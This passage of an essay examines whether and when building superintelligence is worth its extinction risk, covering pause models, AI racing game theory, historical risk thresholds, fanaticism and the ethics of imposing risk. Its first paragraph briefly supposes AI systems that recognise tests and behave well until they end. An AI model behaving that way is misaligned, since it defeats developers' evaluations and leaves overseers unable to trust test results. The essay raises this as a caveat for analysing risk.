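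The model also assumes that dangerous systems don't deliberately hide their dangers during tests. If systems could recognise a test and behave well until it was over, the most dangerous ones might pass most often, and the developer would learn very little from a run of passes. Bostrom himself stresses the more ordinary problem that tests are worthless unless the people in charge are willing and able to act on a bad result.

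### How a pause could backfire

The cost of a pause may include more than the time it takes. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which pausing, or campaigning for a pause, could do harm:

- If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.
- Developers may move to less careful countries or continue in secret, and an exemption for national security could push the work into the military.
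- Countries may cheat on an agreement or accuse one another of cheating, which could lead to conflict.
- The apparatus needed to enforce a pause could make governments more totalitarian.
- Computers and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that progress is explosive when it ends.

Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of these is, so we can't tell from the list whether a pause would be worthwhile. Some items concern badly designed pauses, and a better design might avoid them. Others, such as campaigners losing credibility when no disaster follows, could happen even if nobody paused. He adds that a failed campaign might do some good, for example by bringing in more money for safety research.

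Explosive progress after a pause could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Gan considers a 12-month pause at the start of his scenario, during which nobody learns anything but computing power keeps growing. The developer then spends less time running the most dangerous systems because it moves through those stages faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause starts after about month 13, the probability rises instead. The early pause helps only if rushing doesn't make each step more dangerous, and Gan warns that the pause could add risk if it does.

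The AI Futures Project worries more about this after a long international agreement than after a short American pause, because far more unused computing power could build up. Its earlier plan for such an agreement included "mutually assured compute destruction", meant to stop anyone from using that computing power if the agreement collapsed.

### If someone will build it anyway

AI developers often defend themselves by saying that if they stopped, someone less careful would build superintelligence instead. Even if someone else probably would build it, the argument works on safety grounds only if stopping would leave the total risk unchanged or increase it.

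Suppose a company thinks its own system would carry a 10% risk of extinction and its rival's 20%, and that whoever succeeds first ends the race. If the company stops, the risk is 20% × q, where q is the probability that the rival goes on to build superintelligence. Carrying on is therefore safer only if q is above 50%. If the rival, under less pressure, used the extra time to cut its risk to 12%, q would have to be above 83%. If the rival were no more dangerous than the company itself, stopping could never increase the risk.

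The argument therefore depends on the company's rivals being more dangerous than it is. Each company may sincerely believe this, but two companies can't each be less dangerous than the other.

The argument also assumes that the first success ends the race. If the rival would build its system regardless, and nobody could stop it from going wrong, two launches would carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, compared with 20% for the rival's alone. The company would increase the danger even though its own system was safer.

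Under the proposed limit of 1% a month, each company adds its own risk. Three companies at the limit for 18 months create a 42% risk, and if one withdrew, the other two would create about 30%. For the withdrawal to achieve nothing, the remaining two would each have to raise their risk from 1% to about 1.5% a month. They might well do that if they took over the missing company's staff and customers, but anyone who claims they would has to show it, because they could carry on without raising their risk.

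If the leader waits, its rivals may slow down too. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. And if security is so poor that Chinese spies can steal an American system soon after it's finished, delaying that system would also delay China's access to it.

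A government can't use the argument that rivals will carry on anyway when it could regulate those rivals together. If three companies all carry on because each expects the other two to, the prediction is correct only because all of them act on it, and a law stopping all three would make it false. The argument still applies to foreign rivals, and a government that stopped its own companies forever would have to assume that other countries would stop too.

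### Why rivals who want to stop may not

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such an agreement should be so hard to get.

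*Racing to the Precipice*, an earlier paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), models an AI race in which each developer chooses once how much safety to give up for speed, so nobody can watch a rival and respond. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can each stop at any time but can't restart. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Further progress by the leading firm may cause a disaster that ends profits for both.

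A firm keeps going as long as another year of progress would raise its future profits by a larger percentage than the yearly risk of disaster. Suppose that a year of progress makes the whole market 3% more valuable, and that a firm advancing while its rival stands still would earn another 5% by taking customers from it. The firms would stop when the risk reached 3% a year if market shares were fixed, but when they compete for customers, they may carry on until it reaches 8%. Below 8%, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does, so what Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos makes sense only for firms that believe the risk is already higher than that.

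Once it has, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, a firm loses nothing by stopping first, because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. But the firms consider only their own profits, not the other people the disaster would kill, so even firms that cooperate perfectly may stop much too late for everyone else.

Cooperation can fail if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Until the other firm notices, it keeps advancing, taking customers from the firm that stopped and prolonging the risk of disaster. If the delay would be too long, each firm does better to keep racing as long as it expects the other to. Both can then continue until disaster is certain, even though each would have stopped if it could have seen the other stop.

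In the simplest version of the model, this can happen when the average time to notice is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (r × α),

where λ is the hazard, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and r is the discount rate. A more dangerous technology makes the firms more willing to stop, so cooperation survives longer delays. The numerical example in *Racing to Ruin* sets λ at 1, α at 0.5, β at 0.25 and r at 0.1. If these are yearly rates, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years. It's hard to imagine a leading AI company hiding its progress for that long, so slow detection alone is not a convincing explanation of the race, at least when the danger is this extreme.

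### How much trust would stopping take?

Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm suspects the other of being "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. The table covers the same example when a firm takes two years on average to notice that its rival has stopped.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | The firms always race until disaster |
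| About 9% to 17% | They may both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Stopping at once is still possible, and two willing firms rarely race forever |

In the middle row, neither firm will risk stopping first, but both would stop on an agreed date. An announcement by one firm won't be enough, so they need an agreement. With more trust, a firm can sensibly stop first and expect a willing rival to follow. If each firm puts the chance that the other is willing at 50%, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4%. With very little trust, neither agreeing on a date nor stopping first works.

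When trust is low, slightly faster monitoring can make things worse, though very fast monitoring would help. Suppose each firm sees about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. They could stop together if detection took longer than about 2.3 years on average. If it took between seven months and 2.3 years, they would always race until disaster, because each would lose little by continuing until it had proof that the other had stopped. Stopping first would become worthwhile only if detection took less than about seven months.

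The thresholds in the example are encouragingly low only because it assumes the technology is so dangerous. A hazard of 1 a year means a 63% chance of disaster within a year, and almost anyone who believed that would want to stop. But real companies disagree about the danger. A rival whose leaders think the risk is close to zero would behave like the "crazy" firm without being irrational. To trust a rival, a company therefore needs to know what the rival's leaders believe about AI as well as whether they keep their promises.

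The result also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a technology that stays dangerous afterwards, as existing systems do in Gan's model. A firm then compares its extra profits with how quickly the danger is growing, because stopping wouldn't remove the existing danger. If the existing danger is high, the firm has less of a future to protect and may race for longer. A warning that today's systems are already very dangerous could therefore make a firm less willing to stop, unless stopping also meant switching those systems off.

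In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

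The promise of evaluators doesn't slow anyone down, but it could make a later agreement easier to keep, because evaluators inside a company might notice within weeks whether it had stopped. They wouldn't reveal what happens in China. The AI Futures Project thinks an American slowdown could gain at most a year or so if China didn't join it, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

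## Can any benefit justify a risk above zero?

In every calculation so far, some risk of extinction is acceptable if the benefits are large enough or waiting does enough harm. Some people reject this because they think nobody may gamble with humanity's survival for any benefit, so the only acceptable probability of catastrophe is zero. An advantage of this position is that it requires no estimate of how good success would be. But nobody could follow it literally, and a version people can follow needs a threshold below which a risk is acceptable.

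In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has started to lift. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse. If the chance were 10⁻³⁰, Häggström wouldn't object, because he runs a far greater risk whenever he crosses a street. He thinks crossing a street also has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a global catastrophe, since trivial events sometimes have enormous consequences, as when a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. Someone who accepted no risk of catastrophe could therefore never cross a street.

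### If extinction is infinitely bad

One way to make the strict position precise is to give extinction a value of minus infinity. Building superintelligence then has the expected value

(1 − p) × V₁ + p × (−∞) = −∞,

however small p is, as long as it isn't zero, and however large V₁ is, as long as it is finite.

An infinite penalty for extinction is meant to make people careful, and it does rule out a launch with a 10% risk. But it also gives the same value to a launch with a one-in-a-billion risk, and even to crossing the street if that has any chance of leading to extinction. It therefore gives people no reason to prefer the safer of two risky options. A developer who cut the risk from 10% to 1% would have achieved nothing by this measure, because both launches are infinitely bad.

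Infinite rewards cause the same trouble. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The philosopher Alan Hájek replied in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) that someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe has the same expected reward as a believer, since half of infinity is still infinity. If superintelligence might bring infinite good as well as infinite harm, its expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

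### If avoiding extinction comes first

A more careful version ranks options by their chance of extinction and uses everything else only to break ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. It correctly ranks a 1% risk as better than a 10% risk. But two real options almost never have exactly the same chance of extinction, so in practice nothing else would count.

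Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If curing it raised the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, lexical priority would require us to leave it uncured. With 8.2 billion people alive, that added risk amounts to 0.008 expected deaths. The expected loss is still small by comparison if we count future generations. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, and a trillionth of that is 10,000, or a thousandth of one year's deaths from cancer.

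Lexical priority might not even count against building superintelligence. In the earlier example where a launch carried a 10% risk but made humanity safer afterwards, building was the safer choice over any period longer than about 117 years. Someone who puts long-run survival first would then have to build it, even if it made everyone's life much worse.

### When every option carries some risk

Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because each carries some risk. The same objection applies to a flat ban on extinction risk. Ord puts the risk from everything except AI at 9% a century, so the ban would forbid both building superintelligence and not building it.

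Nobody could prove that an option met such a rule, either. When physicists planned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), some people feared it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth into strange matter. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions, and the Moon has survived them for billions of years, so the danger must be small. But as *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* explains, this kind of evidence can only put an upper limit on the probability, not show that it is zero. There isn't even this much evidence that superintelligence would be safe, since nothing like it has occurred in nature.

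Supporters of the strict position can repair it by narrowing it, perhaps to a rule that nobody may knowingly create an extinction risk above some threshold when a safer option is available. Under this rule, people could still cross the street, and nobody would be to blame for the risk from asteroids. They could also build superintelligence if every alternative were at least as dangerous.

The narrower rule still forbids a lot. Suppose a launch today carries a 10% risk of extinction, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. After ten years, the launch risk is about 3.5%, and adding the background risk over that decade brings the total to about 4.5%. If the threshold is below 10%, the rule forbids launching today, no matter how much good the launch would do.

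Regulators in other industries often use a rule with a similar structure. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe a common system with two thresholds. Above the upper threshold, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Below the lower threshold, the company doesn't have to reduce the risk any further.

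Official guidance often tells companies to ignore benefits once a risk is above the upper threshold. Koessler and her colleagues think this is right when a company applies the threshold, but that whoever sets it must take benefits into account. "No benefit justifies this risk" can therefore be a sensible rule for a company deciding whether to launch, even though society weighed the benefits when it chose the rule. Once a company knows how large a risk is, it has a strong incentive to find that risk acceptable, which is a good reason to set the limit beforehand.

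### Three in a million

The best-known threshold for an acceptable risk of destroying the world comes from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues whether an atomic explosion could fuse the nitrogen in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

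In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in The American Weekly. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, she wrote that he would let the project continue only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as adding that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The science writer John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter and looks like a mistake.

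Compton may well have said this, but it is very doubtful that anybody calculated it. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the Manhattan Project's own report on the question contains no probability, nor any result from which to calculate one. Bethe at first blamed the interviewer, writing in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, when Kent contacted him through a colleague, Bethe suggested instead that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected an article in which he appeared to gamble with the human race.

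The figure is therefore reasonable evidence of what Compton considered acceptable in 1959, but poor evidence that anyone applied such a limit in 1945. The interview also shows that the strict position is hard to hold. Buck quotes Compton as saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than running the chance of ending humanity, yet by his own account he then accepted a chance of slightly under three in a million.

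Häggström compares the bomb test to the release of GPT-4 in 2023. The bomb physicists ended their report by calling further work highly desirable. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without human help, but that the risks needed more research. Both the test and the release went ahead, and in each case the people in charge turned out to be right about the danger, though neither report specified how small a risk would have been small enough.

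### The limits in other industries

America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a safety goal for people who live near a nuclear power plant. Their chance of dying promptly in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their chance of dying in all other accidents. If their chance of dying in other accidents is about one in 2,000 a year, the goal comes to one in two million a year. The NRC has a similar goal for cancer. Its *Nuclear Reactor Risk* dates these goals to a 1986 policy statement, which guided later regulation but was not binding.

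According to Koessler and her colleagues, British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The American limit for airliners is one in a billion per flight-hour, or three in a million a year for a plane that flies 3,000 hours annually. This equals Compton's figure, but an air crash kills at most a few hundred people.

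Many regulators are stricter about accidents that could kill many people at once. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, one British limit for transporting dangerous substances allows a yearly chance of one in a million, while a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations allows one in 100 billion. The Dutch nuclear rule allows 10 × N deaths with a yearly probability of at most 10⁻⁵/N², so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. For an accident that kills all 8.2 billion people, the formula gives a limit of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ a year. Nobody designed it for extinction, and the risk of extinction from natural disasters already far exceeds that limit.

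Kent tried to work out a limit for physics experiments that might destroy the Earth. He thinks the risk should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year to be consistent with existing radiation policy, even if future generations count for nothing. Some of the scientists involved had much looser standards. One group wrote in its first paper on RHIC that an upper bound of about one in 10,000 on the chance of catastrophe still left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the remark after Kent criticised it.

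Kent's limit is a billion times smaller than Ord's estimate of the yearly risk from natural disasters. An experiment that exactly met the limit would offset its own risk if it cut the natural risk by a billionth. The limit seems too strict for a technology that might prevent other catastrophes, but is easier to defend for an experiment whose only benefit is knowledge.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

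The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a far more permissive limit in *Should GPT exist?*, written in February 2023 while he was working on safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

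Some readers took this 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. He explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that it wasn't, but he then separately estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. In *On being wrong about AI*, he later joked that he had taken the geometric mean of the roughly 50% his rationalist friends would call sane and the roughly 0.1% his other friends would, which comes to 2.2%. He also thought that a catastrophe in which AI was only one of the causes was much more likely.

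Häggström describes the Faust parameter more broadly, as the extinction risk at which continued AI development is still acceptable. This definition is more useful for deciding whether to build superintelligence, but it differs from Aaronson's bargain, in which the reward was knowledge. Someone who would accept a 2% risk of extinction to cure every disease might not accept it to understand quantum gravity.

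Häggström also warns against applying the number to one product at a time, because risks accumulate over repeated releases. A threshold for extinction has to cover all releases from every company. American regulators handled a small version of this problem in rocket launches by replacing separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three.

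### The limits on one scale

The table shows how many expected deaths each limit would allow if it applied to the risk of extinction for today's 8.2 billion people. The yearly limits allow that number each year, while Compton's and Aaronson's cover the whole gamble.

| Limit | Probability | Period | What it covers | Expected deaths at the same risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent's proposal | 1 in 10¹⁵ | A year | The end of life on Earth | 0.000008 |
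| Swiss installations | 1 in 10¹¹ | A year | An accident that kills 1,000 | 0.08 |
| American nuclear power | 1 in 2 million | A year | The death of one person nearby | 4,100 |
| British nuclear power, lower limit | 1 in a million | A year | The death of one member of the public | 8,200 |
| American aviation | 3 in a million | A year of 3,000 flight-hours | The loss of one aircraft | 25,000 |
| Compton | 3 in a million | Total | The burning of the atmosphere | 25,000 |
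| British nuclear power, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | A year | The death of one member of the public | 820,000 |
| Aaronson | 2% | Total | An existential catastrophe | 164 million |

A 10% risk of extinction means about 820 million expected deaths among people now alive, five times as many as Aaronson's limit allows and more than 30,000 times as many as Compton's. The AI Futures Project gives 1% a month as an example of a limit, which would permit a risk of 11% in a year. Scher and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperforms people at every task. Anyone who takes such estimates seriously can object to the risk without insisting on zero, because it is far above every limit in the table.

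But the limits from other industries can't settle how much risk superintelligence is worth. Koessler and her colleagues accept that greater benefits justify a looser threshold, and they think AI's benefits may have no parallel in other industries. The shipping industry used airlines' revenues to estimate how much benefit should outweigh one death. That method would miss much of what people hope for from AI, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the world than to the company that makes it.

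By the break-even formula, someone who would accept at most a 2% risk thinks success would make the future only about 2% better, and someone whose limit is one in a million thinks it would make the future only a millionth better. Hardly anyone who argues about superintelligence believes the potential gain is so small. A very low limit therefore needs another justification, for example that nobody may impose such a risk on others, or that official estimates are likely to be too low.

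The second reason is a good one because a calculation of a tiny risk may itself be wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg observed in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose an expert argument puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being mistaken, in which case the risk is 1%. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. No current argument about superintelligence is reliable enough to show that the risk is below one in a million, so a limit that low would in effect ban building it until the science improves.

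Because estimates of the risk are so unreliable, Koessler and her colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not yet determine them. They recommend using these thresholds mainly to decide which capabilities should trigger extra safety measures, because a model's capabilities are easier to test than the risk it poses.

At least one AI company has left its limit vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 4% for how it had set its risk tolerance. The company had promised to avoid "severe harm" without defining it, and had given no standard for the risk of misaligned AI. The assessment called for a maximum risk stated in terms of probability and severity. Publishing a limit, even one of 2% that would horrify many people, would let them debate whether it was acceptable.

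### Pascal's wager in reverse

The strict position makes one outcome so bad that its probability no longer matters. An enormous benefit can also make the probability of disaster almost irrelevant. In the break-even formula, the acceptable risk approaches 100% as the value of success grows, so someone who promises a good enough future can defend almost any gamble. If success let people live for a million years instead of 1,400, a launch with a 99.99% chance of killing everyone would give them 100 years on average, compared with 40 if nobody launched.

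Opponents of AI can get equally extreme results. Häggström calculates that if releasing a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected death toll would be 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. Including 10¹⁶ future people raises the figure to 10 billion. With Bostrom's largest estimates of the future population, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction gives trillions of expected deaths, so even crossing the street, which might carry that much risk, would count as an atrocity. Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 seriously, but he won't declare the release wrong on that basis alone, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by huge stakes.

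A 10% risk of extinction is too large to dismiss by comparing it to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an enormous payoff decides what to do. People insure their houses against much less likely losses. The comparison does apply to people who would ban something over a one-in-a-trillion risk, and to people who would accept near-certain extinction for a small chance of paradise.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends such reasoning in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022). He uses "fanaticism" to mean the view that for any certain benefit, and any probability however small, there is some finite prize so large that a chance of winning it is better. One of his examples is a choice between spending $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one life and spending it on research with a minuscule chance of making vast numbers of happy lives possible. He accepts that preferring the research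 seems absurd, but argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse absurdities.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to avoid the problem. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. This looks like an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years for another 0.1% reduction in the chance, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

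Each trade looked good, but together they exchanged a certain year for almost no chance of getting anything. Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond. We can be "reckless" and accept the last ticket. We can be "timid" and refuse some trade along the way to avoid a tiny extra risk, however much larger the prize becomes. Or we can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. All three are uncomfortable, and the last would make it hard to compare more than two options.

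### What a limit on value costs

Timid views usually put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Suppose a future x times as good as the status quo, by ordinary measures, has the value 2x/(x + 1). The status quo is then worth 1 and no future is worth more than 2, so even an infinitely good future justifies an extinction risk of at most 1 − 1/2, or 50%. A future 35 times as good as the status quo is worth about 1.94 and justifies a risk of up to 49%, compared with 97% without the limit.

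If value has an upper limit, the highest acceptable risk is therefore above zero, but no promised benefit can raise it to 100%. Jones's model of consumption works the same way when γ is 2, which is why even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 14% in the model's simplest version. That maximum depends on where one sets the limit on value, though, and there is no obvious way to measure that.

This approach is most restrictive for people in a very good world. If the world were already 999 times as good as it is now, it would be worth 1.998, and its inhabitants would have to refuse a 0.2% risk of extinction even for a future a trillion times better than their own. It is odd that no improvement, however large, could justify that risk, though perhaps people that fortunate should be cautious.

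Applying the limit to the whole of history gives a stranger result. Suppose the past contained nine times as much good as the future we can expect without superintelligence. History would then have a value of 1.8 if we went extinct, about 1.82 if we never built superintelligence, and about 1.96 if we built it successfully. The break-even risk would be 88%, compared with 49% if the past contained nothing good. Evidence that the ancient Egyptians were much happier than we thought would therefore be a reason to accept a higher risk of extinction to build superintelligence.

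Wilkinson uses this kind of dependence on remote events to argue for fanaticism. Someone could apply the limit on value only to the future, but a happy civilisation in a distant galaxy would then create the same problem. Even so, the limit seems easier to accept than a 99.99% risk of extinction. It also affects the decision about superintelligence less than the paradox might suggest, because most published estimates of the danger are between 1% and 99%. The limit matters mainly to people who would accept risks of 90% or more because the possible benefit is so large.

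### What Yudkowsky and Soares actually claim

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on superintelligence, but their argument doesn't depend on refusing small risks. They think catastrophe would be almost certain if anybody built it with anything like present methods, and the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a prediction of that outcome.

If they are right, building now is a bad bet even by the standards most favourable to it. Bostrom assumes people would live 1,400 years on average if superintelligence goes well. A 99% risk of extinction reduces that average to 14 years, compared with 40 if nobody builds superintelligence. At a 90% risk the average would be 140 years, so someone who counts only the life expectancy of people alive today would prefer building now to never building.

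They don't seem to want zero risk forever, either. Bostrom notes that although their proposed treaty has no end date, they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition safely. No team could make a launch completely safe, so they would presumably accept some risk if it were low enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom about both how dangerous superintelligence is today and how quickly safety could improve. If the risk is 99% but safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's timing rule for living people is in about 16 years. If safety work barely reduces the risk, his model leads to their conclusion that nobody should launch at all.

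## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf?

If a patient refuses an operation with a 99% chance of success, a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs him, even if he recovers. Similarly, even if the break-even formula shows that building superintelligence is a good bet for everyone, it doesn't show that anyone has the right to place that bet.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) illustrates the difference in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* with a gas leak at a chemical factory. If the manager sends in the only competent repairman, he has a 90% chance of dying. If she releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying, which means ten deaths on average. Sending the repairman has the better expected value, but Hansson thinks a rational manager may refuse because it would be unfair to him. The calculation ignores who bears the gains and losses, and whether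 the repairman volunteers or the manager forces him to go.

To compare different accounts of imposing risk, suppose a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and people would live another 40 years without it. The table shows three ways the benefits might be distributed if the launch succeeds.

| If the launch succeeds | Average life expectancy at launch | Life expectancy of the other 99% |
|---|---|---|
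| Everyone lives 1,400 years | 1,260 years | 1,260 years |
| 1% live 1,400 years and the rest live 50 | 57 years | 45 years |
| 1% live 1,400 years and the rest live 40 | 48 years | 36 years |

All three launches raise the average above 40 years, so all three are good bets by that standard. But in the third, 99% of people each lose four years of life expectancy so that the other 1% may live for centuries.

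### A right against risk

If people have a right not to be killed, perhaps they also have a right not to face any added risk of being killed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how high the chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing that chance is itself a violation. A right against any added risk would forbid driving through a town. Ignoring risks below some minimum probability would solve this, but Nozick saw no principled place to set the minimum. Hansson explains that under traditional theories of rights, even stealing a penny is a violation. Since these theories have no lower limit for harm, it is hard to justify one for probability.

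Nozick's problem is about slight risks, though, and a 10% risk isn't slight. We can be unsure whether a one-in-a-million risk violates a stranger's rights and still be sure that it's wrong to play Russian roulette with his life. On a strict theory of rights, all three launches are wrong, including the one that would give everyone 1,400 years.

People can waive a right by consenting. But Hansson points out that if every risk required the actual consent of everyone exposed to it, we could all veto one another's cars and coal fires. The problem is less severe for superintelligence, because ordinary life would go on if somebody vetoed a launch. Still, among 8.2 billion people somebody would refuse, and a single refusal would deny the benefits to everyone who wanted them.

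Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts this helps, because nobody has shown that people with different attitudes to risk would reach the same agreement. Someone who is risk-neutral about years of life would accept the first launch at once, while a very cautious person might accept no launch.

Companies can't substitute a warning for people's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example in which city officials have to remove hazardous waste and tell residents to stay indoors. A resident who climbs over the barriers to look is responsible for her own injuries, because she had a fair chance to avoid them. When AI researchers say in public that their work might kill everyone, people learn about the danger but have no way to avoid it.

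### Exchanging risks fairly

Hansson starts from a right not to be endangered by others and asks what could override it. He rejects the rule that total benefits must exceed total risks, since it allows one person's benefit to justify another person's danger. A rule that each risk must benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's car journey, though she gains from living in a society where people may drive. So Hansson proposes that people may expose someone to a risk only if the risk belongs to a wider system of shared risks that is "equitable" and leaves the exposed person better off.

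He included "equitable" because of societies in which one class does all the dangerous work. That class might be slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives in safety and takes most of the benefits.

The first launch could meet Hansson's standard, because everyone would run the same risk for the same reward. The third clearly fails it. The second resembles his two-class society, since ordinary people gain five years of life expectancy while the lucky 1% gain more than 1,200. That launch works to everyone's advantage, but hardly anyone would call the shares fair.

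By this standard, a company that wants to launch a superintelligence has to settle who will benefit before it creates the risk. A promise to share the benefits later may be worth very little, because whoever controls the superintelligence might no longer need anyone's cooperation. The company would also need to be part of a system in which people expose one another to risk under common rules, as drivers do. But most people will never be in a position to endanger an AI company in return.

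### What could anyone justify to each person?

According to contractualism, a theory developed mainly by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action is right if one could justify it to every person affected. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so they would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a headache.

Risky activities are a problem for contractualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until one kills him in an accident that is nobody's fault. A contractualist who judges policies by their outcomes seems to have to forbid driving, because Bob has a stronger complaint than anyone a ban would have inconvenienced. The philosopher Johann Frick avoids this conclusion by judging a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. By that standard, the benefits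 of cars were worth the small risk of death for Bob himself.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of none. The third protects everyone except 1,000 children whose names the doctors already know. About 1,000 children die with the second or third vaccine, but Frick prefers the second to the first and the first to the third. If a healthy life is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child, so a doctor who chose it could tell every family that she had done what was best for their child.

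Frick's argument supports the first launch in the table, which gives everyone 1,260 expected years instead of 40, and apparently the second launch too. But a 10% risk is a hundred times the risk in his example. If the second vaccine failed 10% of the time, it would still be worth 9 to each child, so his argument would still support choosing it over the first, and 100,000 children would die so that the rest could use both legs. Many people who accept Frick's conclusion at a 0.1% risk will hesitate to accept it at 10%.

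The children in the example are also too young to decide for themselves. Doing what is best for someone is a good justification when nobody can ask her, but a poor one when she can answer and has said no. Most of the people superintelligence would endanger are adults who could be asked.

Rüger's own objection begins with a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You have to choose whether he shoots at the one box with thin glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive but be disfigured for life, which lowers their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the thin box, under contractualism you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a higher expected well-being if the villain shoots at the thin box (9.62 rather than 9.52). Rüger can't see why hiding the hostages should make it right to let one of them die.

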